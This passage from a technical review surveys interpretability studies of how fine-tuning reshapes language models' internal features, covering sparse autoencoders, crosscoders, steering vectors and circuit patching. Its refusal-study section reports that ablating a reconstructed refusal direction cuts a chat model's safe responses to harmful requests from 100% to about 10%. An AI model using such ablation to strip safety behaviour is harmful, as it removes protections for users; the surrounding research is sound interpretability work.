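The first step gives every feature in the dictionary a score, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The resulting list z is the activation's code. The second step multiplies each remaining feature's dictionary vector by its score and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation x. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible, and the usual measure of error is the share of the activations' variance that x̂ leaves unexplained.

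Researchers can compare the two models by training an SAE on the base model and applying it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this on the middle layers of three pretrained models and their chat versions. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base SAE worked about as well in the chat model as an SAE trained there, except on unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. The base SAE did not transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually much. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports good transfer at every depth except the deepest in a diffusion language model, which generates text differently from the other models.

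Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger test on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and their chat versions. At each of three depths in every base model, they trained an SAE with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on 2 billion tokens of web text. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added 2 to 3%. On the chat models, the base-model SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on those models.

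About two thirds of the 7 to 8% total therefore came from the change of text alone. The chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as much data, so the gap might be larger if the amounts were equal.

### What good reconstruction can hide

These results show that sums of old dictionary entries can approximate most of a chat model's activations. But unexplained variance is an average, and a small new feature would barely affect it. Suppose fine-tuning creates a new direction that is active on one token in 100 and carries 10% of the variance there. An SAE that missed it completely would leave only 0.1 percentage points more of the variance unexplained.

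The SAE might reconstruct a new direction even if its dictionary has no entry for it. In Gemma-2-2B, the dictionary has 65,536 vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so a mixture of old entries can at least roughly match many new directions. Intruder dimensions raise the same difficulty.

The SAEs for the Qwen models performed almost as well when Galichin and colleagues moved them to the chat versions. They attribute this to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data, but a few extremely large activations could also explain it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such activations can put nearly all of a layer's variance along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score however badly it does elsewhere. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside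 the dominant direction.

Ignoring the first position in each text largely removes the problem for Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance, so doubling the error in all other directions from 33% to 66% would raise the overall error by about 0.1 percentage points. Galichin and colleagues excluded only the special tokens that begin and end a text, so their Qwen results may be much less informative than the others.

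### Different features on the same text

Galichin and colleagues mainly argue that fine-tuning changes when old features activate, which they call feature drift. They ran each base model and its chat version on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each token they kept, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share about 67 at an overlap of 0.5 and about 18 at 0.1.

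They also compared the SAE's error on the chat activation with the squared difference between the chat and base activations. The error was 0.3 to 0.7 times as large, which they take as evidence that the old dictionary captures what is specific to the chat model. It captures some of it, but the error is large enough that the dictionary may be unable to express a substantial part of the change. The low overlap is also partly due to selection, since they measured it only on tokens where the models already disagreed.

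### The refusal study

The best-developed part of *Feature Drift* is about refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction can control whether a chat model refuses a request. One can calculate this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues asked whether they could rebuild it from features in the base model's dictionary.

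They ranked the features by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. They then found the non-negative combination of the top features that came closest to the refusal direction.

| Number of features | Cosine, features found in the base model | Cosine, features found in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
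| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The two lists shared only 5 of their 64 features. The researchers tested the rebuilt directions in the chat model. Ablating the one made from 64 chat-model features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as ablating the original direction did. When they added it on harmless requests, the model refused about half the time. Ablating the direction made from base-model features left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it produced refusals less than 5% of the time.

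The obvious weakness is the cosine of 0.51, which leaves about 74% (1 − 0.51²) of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Surprisingly, ablating such a poor copy worked as well as ablating the original. The copy may contain the part that matters, or it may affect refusal through other directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the second explanation more plausible, because it found geometrically different directions that steer refusal about equally well. Being able to control refusal with these features is therefore weak evidence that they make up the direction the chat model normally uses.

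The contrast between the two lists is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 64 base-model features reach a cosine of 0.34 with the direction, slightly less than 16 chat-model features do, and Galichin and colleagues count the chat-model features as controlling refusal only when there are at least 32. The base-model features may have failed simply because they approximated the direction less well. Some of the difference between the lists may also come from prompt formatting, because the researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a plain line break.

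The base model may have had the direction even if the fit is poor. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024) tried to rebuild the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model using SAEs trained on different text. It took more than 32 features from an SAE trained on web text to beat a single feature from one trained on conversations, although the two SAEs explained fairly similar shares of the variance on conversations (75% and 81%). An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations also rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

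That last result is better evidence for reuse than the drift study's own figures. It suggests that the base model's activations already varied along something close to the refusal direction, and that web text rarely produced that variation. But the result comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination.

None of these experiments shows what the features did before fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues describe the change as repurposing, but they did not ablate the features in the base model or steer it with them. We know only that each feature's activation varied on some of the web text used to train the SAE. Before fine-tuning, a feature could have had no effect on the model's output, been inactive on harmful requests, or served another function.

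### Similar activations, different codes

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations can look stable while their SAE codes change a lot. The base model was Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already instruction-tuned. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others, and applied public SAEs trained on the base model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training.

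| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that meaning changed substantially while the activations stayed stable, but an SAE can turn a tiny change in the activations into a large change in its code. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.99. If fine-tuning swaps the last two scores, the code changes from (5, 3, 0) to (5, 0, 3). The cosine between the codes is 0.74 and the overlap between the active features is one third, although no score moved by more than 0.01.

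Li (2026) shows in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that such swaps are common. Li removed one feature at one layer of a small language model and checked the SAE at the next layer. In 74 to 89% of cases, at least one feature there switched on or off. In those cases, the features that switched accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the SAE's code. In an SAE whose features don't jump at a cutoff, features switching on or off accounted for only 5%.

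Galichin and colleagues used TopK SAEs, so this applies directly to their low overlaps. Chopra's SAEs have a separate threshold for each feature, which also makes a feature's activation jump when it crosses the threshold. Neither study reports a control that moves the base model's activations in random directions by the same distance as fine-tuning did. If random changes altered the codes as much as fine-tuning did, the SAE's sensitivity would be enough to explain the changes in the codes.

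Sensitivity probably isn't the full explanation. Activations at layer 22 moved slightly less in the refusal task than in tool calling, but their codes moved much more. However, the two tasks used different test texts, and tool calling had only 13.

The high similarity of the activations may also be misleading. Suppose 90% of every activation's squared length comes from a part that is the same for all inputs and unchanged by fine-tuning, and the rest has a cosine of only 0.6 with its value before fine-tuning. The overall cosine is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. So the activations Chopra compared may have changed more than their cosine suggests, and their features may have changed less than the codes suggest.

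Chopra's feature counts don't support the paper's claim that refusal training was unusual. The paper bases this claim on refusal training having altered 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for every direction of change it flags, so the counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, the codes for refusal changed more at layer 22, as they did for every task.

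Even a stable code would not be a definitive list of the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features on one layer component of Llama 3 8B. Which features seem to drift therefore depends partly on the training run that produced the SAE.

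### Crosscoders and features that look new

A dictionary trained only on the base model has no entry for a feature that exists only after fine-tuning. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models. In this method, feature j has a single activation fⱼ for a given text but a separate vector d for each model. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activations as

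h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat

If a feature's base vector shrinks to zero while its chat vector does not, the feature appears to belong only to the chat model. Crosscoders find features like this, and a natural interpretation is that they are concepts fine-tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many crosscoder features seemingly unique to the fine-tuned model are artefacts. The original training method penalises each feature by its activation times the combined length of its two vectors, one for each model. If a concept is weaker in the base model, this penalty can push its base vector to zero even though the base model still represents the concept.

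The penalty also doesn't favour shared features. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1 and an activation of f. The total penalty is 2f whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or a separate feature for each model. The crosscoder can therefore split an old concept into two features without increasing the penalty, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

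Latent Scaling checks whether a supposedly chat-only feature really is one by finding the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits each model's activations. Dividing the base multiple by the chat multiple gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. Calculating this ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses makes it possible to tell the two artefacts apart.

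On Gemma-2-2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original method failed the check. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising the lengths of their vectors. Under this limit, splitting a shared concept into two features uses up two of the allowed places instead of one. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed. Some responded to false statements by the user, some to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing.

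These features also affected behaviour. The researchers added them to the base model's activations halfway through the network, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over full responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it captured.

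Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate on different text. The crosscoder uses a shared activation fⱼ for both models, so if a direction is active on one set of prompts in the base model and on another set in the chat model, no single fⱼ can fit both. The crosscoder then needs a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, even though the direction is the same. Latent Scaling would still classify the second as chat-only, because its activations don't help explain the base model. Feature drift would therefore show up in a crosscoder as new features, and the two lines of research may be describing some of the same changes.

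Other work also gives reasons for caution about exclusive features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that exclusive features tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a vector in a standard crosscoder practically never shrinks to exactly zero. It instead reserves part of the dictionary for each model. This may help find differences, but the reserved features are exclusive by design, so their exclusivity isn't evidence that fine-tuning created them.

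### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some fine-tuning changes activations in ways that researchers can detect without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They trained 20 on false facts, for example about baking, and took the other 13 from earlier research, including some trained on risky financial advice. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on unrelated web text, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

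This average difference often revealed the training topic. When the researchers had a model translate it into words, the financial model's difference came out as "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model's answers resemble the training data. An AI agent that could see these results and send each pair of models five prompts identified the broad purpose of training in 91% of cases. An agent that couldn't see the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

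The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the base model's value. The models' predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, and in two of the three models they improved on ordinary text. In the third, which had changed more overall, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than for control directions.

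Mixing in ordinary text during training weakened the traces, even at one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones. It also made the models learn the intended facts less well, especially the Llama model. Chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. The narrow topic was still identifiable when the researchers compared a narrowly tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, so that the difference included both chat training and narrow tuning.

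They warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This matters because much of the evidence that fine-tuning amplifies existing features, including persona features, comes from narrow training. Narrow training can add a constant push along one direction, which is easy to find and to match to something in the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning may instead make many small changes that depend on the input, and a method that works on narrowly tuned models could miss most of them.

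### What comparison alone can settle

The method of comparison can decide whether a change looks old or new:

| What fine-tuning did | With an SAE trained on the base model | With a crosscoder trained on both models |
|---|---|---|
| Made an old direction active on new text | Different old features are active | A chat-only feature can appear |
| Built a new direction | A mixture of old features is active, with some error | A chat-only feature can appear |

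Whether fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation or creates a new one, the change tends to look like reuse when it is measured with a dictionary fixed in advance. Either change can look new if the dictionary was trained on both models. Agreement among many studies that use the same kind of dictionary is therefore weak evidence that their conclusion is right.

A more direct test is to check whether the base model's activations vary with the same property along the direction found in the fine-tuned model. If they do, fine-tuning did not build the direction from nothing, but if they don't, the property may still have been present along another direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version that had undergone reinforcement learning. In both models, a probe could perfectly separate reasoning problems from factual questions, but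 the probes' directions had an average cosine of only 0.445. This shows that a distinction can remain detectable after further training even when its direction changes. It does not show that either model used the distinction to reason, because the prompts' vocabulary alone was enough to separate the two groups almost as well.

Comparing activations cannot establish whether the base model used a direction. In the three-unit network, units 1 and 2 have the same value on every input, so finding out that the output depends on unit 1 and not on unit 2 requires changing each one separately.

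## Moving directions between the base and the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model similar enough to its base model that activations from one still work in the other. A researcher can take a direction from either model and add it to the other's activations. If a direction from the base model produces the new behaviour in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning has probably attached that behaviour to something the base model already represented.

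### A backtracking direction from a base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the most direct version of this test. They studied backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning or expresses doubt about an answer and tries something else, often starting with "Wait". Their base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and their fine-tuned model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training that base model on text from its larger reasoning model, R1.

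They found the direction in three steps:

1. The distilled model wrote reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked.
2. Both models read the same traces while the researchers recorded their residual streams.
3. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over all the sampled positions.

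"Shortly before" means 13 to 8 tokens earlier, which usually falls at the start of the previous sentence. Directions from this window steered the model better than directions from the backtracking sentence. The early window also makes the direction less likely to encode just the word "Wait", which hasn't appeared yet.

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model at layer 10 of 32, the distilled model backtracked much more, about as much as when they added its own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. This resembles unit 2 in the three-unit network. The base model's activations vary with whether the text is about to backtrack, but the model has no readout that turns this variation into backtracking, and fine-tuning seems to have added one.

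The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the similarity is not due to chance. But the models share most of their structure and were given the same text, so their directions for almost any kind of sentence might be this similar. Comparing directions for other kinds of sentence, such as deductions, would show whether 0.74 is unusual.

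### Checks on the backtracking result

A large enough change to a reasoning model's activations, in any direction, might make it backtrack. Ward and colleagues therefore tested five alternatives to the backtracking direction: adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the existing activation, adding a direction computed from deduction sentences, and adding one computed from sentences that set up the problem. The backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect than all five, but noise had some effect too, and the noisy model's text remained coherent.

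They also checked whether the direction simply raises the score of words like "Wait". A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. Applying that matrix to the base model's layer-10 direction did not noticeably raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did raise them, but were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 result rules out a direct path from the direction to the word, but layers 11 to 32 could still convert the direction into "Wait" without the model reconsidering anything.

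That possibility matters because the main measure was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing a keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength checked. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, the figure was about 83%. About a third of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking contained neither keyword. A base model that has never learned to write "Wait" might express doubt in other ways, so the null result in the base model is less certain than the positive result in the distilled one.

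### What the base model might use the direction for

The paper's title says that fine-tuning repurposes the representation, which implies that the representation had an earlier purpose. Ward and colleagues suggest that it stands for some more abstract concept that the two models use differently. But they did not erase the direction from the base model to see what got worse, and when they steered the base model, they looked only for backtracking. If steering had made the base model more hesitant or changed what it wrote about, the keyword count would not have shown it.

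The experiment shows that the base model does not use this direction for backtracking, at least as measured by keywords, but leaves open whether it uses the direction for something else. The direction was active almost everywhere in the distilled model's text, including where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Such a general signal probably has some function, especially if disconnected directions are as rare in Llama's residual stream as they seem to be in GPT-2 Small's. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to have repurposed a direction the base model already used than to have recruited an idle one, but the evidence is indirect and comes from one pair of models.

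It is also unclear how much of the distilled model's own backtracking depends on the direction. Steering had an effect only at moderate strengths, so Ward and colleagues suspected that the model combines several such signals. Erasing the direction from the distilled model would have tested this.

It may encode low confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. They had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it proposed an answer, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones.

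Switching between steering down and steering up along this confidence direction changed the models' probability of backtracking next by 59 to 74 percentage points, compared with 56 to 81 for a direction fitted to the contrast between backtracking and stopping. The second direction moved the models' stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, whereas the confidence direction moved it by 4.3 to 6.1. Confidence therefore seems to influence the decision to backtrack, along with other factors that don't affect the confidence the models report.

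Ward and colleagues' result makes sense if their direction is partly a confidence signal. Tracking uncertainty would help a base model predict text by both hesitant and confident writers, and training on R1's traces could have connected that signal to backtracking. Random noise might also cause backtracking by lowering the model's confidence in its answer. But Cheng and colleagues studied only models that had already learned to reason at length. Nobody has compared the two directions in one model or tested what the confidence direction does in a base model.

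### Steering a base model through a chain of reasoning

Backtracking is only one part of what reasoning models do. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether a base model could carry out the whole process if something told it what kind of step to take next. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a reasoning model guides it. The version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference works as follows:

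1. **Sort the reasoning into categories.** The researchers average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence and train a very small SAE on the averages. Each of its features becomes a category, such as breaking a problem down, calculating or stating an answer. A language model names the categories from examples.
2. **Find where the models differ.** The base model reads solutions by the reasoning model. A disagreement token is one where the base model's top guess for the next token differs from what the reasoning model wrote. The SAE assigns each disagreement to a category.
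3. **Fit a steering vector to each category.** Training adjusts the vectors so that the base model predicts the reasoning model's token at these disagreements. The base model's weights stay frozen.
4. **Run the hybrid.** As the base model writes, the reasoning model reads along, and its activations determine which vector to apply and when.

The shift added to the base model's activation h is α(h, c)V_c, where V_c is the vector for category c and α is a strength that a small extra network calculates from h.

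In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The steered model first got 1, rejected this as too low, and tried specific numbers until it found the correct answer, 17, while the unsteered model gave a wrong answer.

The usual summary of such results is the share of the gap recovered:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

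The hybrid recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and 11% for distilled models. The 11% average includes QwQ-32B, whose training combined reinforcement learning and distillation. The average for the four purely distilled models is about 8.5%.

The distilled models' hybrids did worse even though more of their tokens were steered, on average 12 to 24% compared with 5 to 12% for the Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrids. They probably did worse because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces, whereas distillation supplies text that the base model would almost never write. However, other differences could also have affected the comparison. The two groups use partly different base models, and the solutions used to fit the vectors were cut off at 2,048 tokens, which probably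 removed the later parts of many of the distilled models' long traces.

### How much the reasoning model contributes

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported much better results for distilled models and made more of the largest figure, 91%.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0% | 17.7% |
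| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 distilled, 8B | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distilled, 14B | 64.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distilled, 32B | 81.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 57.9% | 91% |

The four distilled pairs average about 42% here and about 8.5% in the later version. QwQ's recovery must have fallen too. If every pair counts equally, the later version's two averages imply that QwQ recovered only about a fifth of its gap. Some of the high figures on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) also come from very small differences, such as the 81.8%, which is 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2.

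The two versions set the steering strength differently. The first generated tokens at several strengths and over several stretches of text, then kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore selected among candidate words as well as kinds of step. This selection seems to have affected the scores. For Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the hybrid scored 93.0% with a wide range of settings and 89.6% with a narrower range, below the base model's 90.8%. In the later version, the small network sets the strength from the base model's activation.

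In experiments with QwQ and the competition problems of MATH500, Venhoff and colleagues also removed parts of the first version's hybrid. One part was a general "bias" vector, fitted to the reasoning model's writing as a whole rather than to any one category.

| What steered the base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% |
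| Bias vector and category vectors, with categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| QwQ-32B itself | 86.4% |

They conclude that the hybrid needs the right vectors at the right times. But the bias vector alone, which gives a general push towards the reasoning model's style, supplied 13.4 of the 21 points that the hybrid gained. The remaining 7 points or so support their conclusion, but the bias vector's larger share doesn't fit well with the claim that fine-tuning mainly teaches timing.

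The timing of the steering may carry information about the particular problem. Venhoff and colleagues argue that about 15 fixed vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true, but the argument doesn't cover the schedule for applying them. Suppose an answer is 400 tokens long, the hybrid steers 12% of them, and there are ten categories. Choosing the positions and categories could convey up to about 370 bits for that one problem. (The 13-parameter update held 208 bits for all problems together.) Much of the schedule must be predictable from the text, so the real figure is lower. Still, if the reasoning model tends to trigger a checking step when the answer so far is wrong, the trigger gives the base model information about the answer.

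Fitting the vectors at disagreement tokens raises a similar doubt. The base model was about to continue differently at those tokens, so a vector may work by raising the probability of a few words that start the right kind of sentence. The base model would still produce the sensible rest of the sentence. To measure how much the guidance contributes, one could let the reasoning model write the tokens at the steered positions and leave the base model's activations unchanged. If that worked as well as the hybrid, the vectors would add little to the case for hidden reasoning mechanisms. A second control could choose the schedule with a probe on the base model, so that the hybrid received no information from the reasoning model while running.

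Base models and hybrids were only asked to answer the question, while reasoning models were told to reason step by step. The prompt therefore can't be what makes the hybrid reason. But a step-by-step prompt might have closed part of the same gap without any steering.

### Why one base model resists and another responds

The two steering studies seem to contradict each other. Ward and colleagues could not make a base model backtrack, while the hybrid's base model checked and corrected its own work. The difference may be partly due to the models. Ward and colleagues used a distilled Llama and its base model, and that same pair recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH500 in the first hybrid study.

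The directions also come from different procedures. Ward and colleagues subtracted averages, which finds a direction along which the base model's activations vary when it reads text that is about to backtrack. Such a direction can have a value but no suitable readout, like unit 2. The hybrid's vectors come from training, which finds directions that change what the base model writes. These can have a readout that ordinary text never activates, like unit 3. Both kinds of direction could exist in the same base model, and fine-tuning could then connect them. That would be the same kind of edit that makes the patching illusion possible, but nobody has yet looked for it in these models.

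### Entity tracking before and after arithmetic training

A researcher can also copy whole activations from one model to the other instead of adding a chosen direction. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to study entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where. Their prompts described seven boxes with sentences like "The apple is in Box F" and ended with "Box F contains the". They studied the base model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Two of these had been fine-tuned on arithmetic, which has no obvious connection with boxes, but both were much better at the task than the base model.

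The researchers first looked for the base model's circuit, a small set of components that can perform the task when every other component is held at its average output. They considered only attention heads and left all the MLPs in place. The circuit has 72 heads and works by position. One group finds where the prompt mentioned the box, another passes that position to the end of the prompt, and a third retrieves the object from that position.

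They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads scored 1% or less. The old circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, and in the arithmetic models it works better than the entire base model. Each group of heads also kept its role.

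To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran the base model and an arithmetic model on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of some heads in the base model with those of the same heads in the arithmetic model. Replacing the heads that retrieve the object raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' full accuracy. Replacing the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy substantially.

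The later layers of the base model could evidently use the improved signal without further training, so that part of the readout already existed. This is good evidence that arithmetic training did not build a separate mechanism for tracking objects. It is not evidence of recruitment, though, since the base model was already using the circuit to get 66% of the answers right.

Recruitment might explain the rest of the improvement. When the researchers searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found about 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The roughly 100 additional heads performed the same roles as the original ones. In the base model, they may have been doing something else, or doing the same job too weakly for the search to detect. The patches that restored full accuracy used heads from these larger circuits, so that result can't be attributed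 to the original 72 heads alone.

### Where a change takes effect and where it starts

Patching a late component can make it look as though the improvement happened there. The heads that retrieve the object take input from earlier heads, so their output in the arithmetic model already includes every earlier improvement. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a simple example in which u feeds v and v determines the score. Suppose fine-tuning raises u by 1, which raises v by 1. Patching either u or v alone improves the score by 1, and patching both still improves it by only 1, so adding the separate effects would count the same change twice.

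*Weight Patching* (2026) draws the corresponding distinction between where a behaviour takes effect while the model runs and where in the weights it originates. Cross-model activation patching is suited to finding where the behaviour takes effect. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) proposes one way to study how early and late layers depend on each other. It measures the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones, both after the base model's early layers and after the fine-tuned model's. If the fine-tuned late layers help only when they follow the fine-tuned early layers, they rely on changes in those early layers.

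Asiaee found that the effect of fine-tuning can be concentrated in a few components. In three specialised versions of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, copying the activations of five heads or MLP blocks into the base model recovered over 90% of the improvement on general-knowledge and biomedical questions. The improvement on mathematics was less concentrated. Asiaee measured improvement by the probability of the reference answer followed by an end-of-text token, so some of it may come from learning the expected format.

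The same study compared LoRA adapters with the same number of trained parameters, placed in different parts of the network. How well an adapter learned didn't depend only on whether it was placed at the components that patching had identified. A few components can therefore carry a new behaviour without being the best place to train it, and finding them doesn't establish what training had to change.

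All of these patches copy everything a component outputs. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests reuse more directly by copying only chosen directions. It identified a plane with a periodic structure in the model's activations and copied the fine-tuned model's position in that plane into the base model. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to only 37.3%. It rose to 73.0% when the patch instead copied a small number of directions along which the two models' activations differed most. Sixteen such directions at layer 18 were enough to reach 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

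So the improvement fit into very few dimensions, but most of it did not lie in a neat, interpretable structure inside the model. The base model's later layers could read those 16 directions, which again suggests that the readout existed before fine-tuning. But the researchers picked the directions because the models differed along them, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning built or reused them.

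### When fine-tuning changes the connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier circuit studies mostly used tasks the base model could already do. They chose arithmetic tasks on which Pythia-1.4B scored only 10 to 47%, and fine-tuned it on each. Accuracy on adding and subtracting numbers up to 100 rose from 46.9 to 96.8% when they trained all the weights, and accuracy on continuing number sequences rose from 15.7 to 91.5%.

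The circuits Wang and colleagues studied consist of components and the connections between them. They scored every connection for its influence on the output, kept the top 5%, and repeated this at ten points during fine-tuning. To measure change, they counted the components or connections that entered or left the circuit between one point and the next, averaged this over training, and divided by the number in the original circuit. By this measure, connections changed two to three times as much as components. Most of the changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by rewiring existing components.

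Some of the difference between connections and components comes from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one connection. If a head has ten connections and training replaces three, 30% of its connections have changed but the number of components hasn't. Connections near the 5% cutoff can also enter and leave the circuit because of tiny changes in their scores, the same problem that makes SAE codes look unstable. Repeating the search on slightly different data at a single point in training, and calculating the same rate of change, would show how much of the turnover is noise.

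Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the changes matter by using them to decide where to train. They gave LoRA a higher rank in the five layers whose connections had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. Ordinary LoRA with more than twice as many trained parameters reached 80.5%. So the layers whose connections changed most seem to be useful places to train, at least for these tasks.

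### What explains the disagreement

One study found that fine-tuning strengthens the old circuit, and the other that it forms a new one. Their conditions were quite different:

| | Entity tracking | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| What fine-tuning taught | Arithmetic or conversation | The task being tested |
| Base model's accuracy | 66% | 10–47% |
| What the researchers compared | Attention heads | Components and connections |
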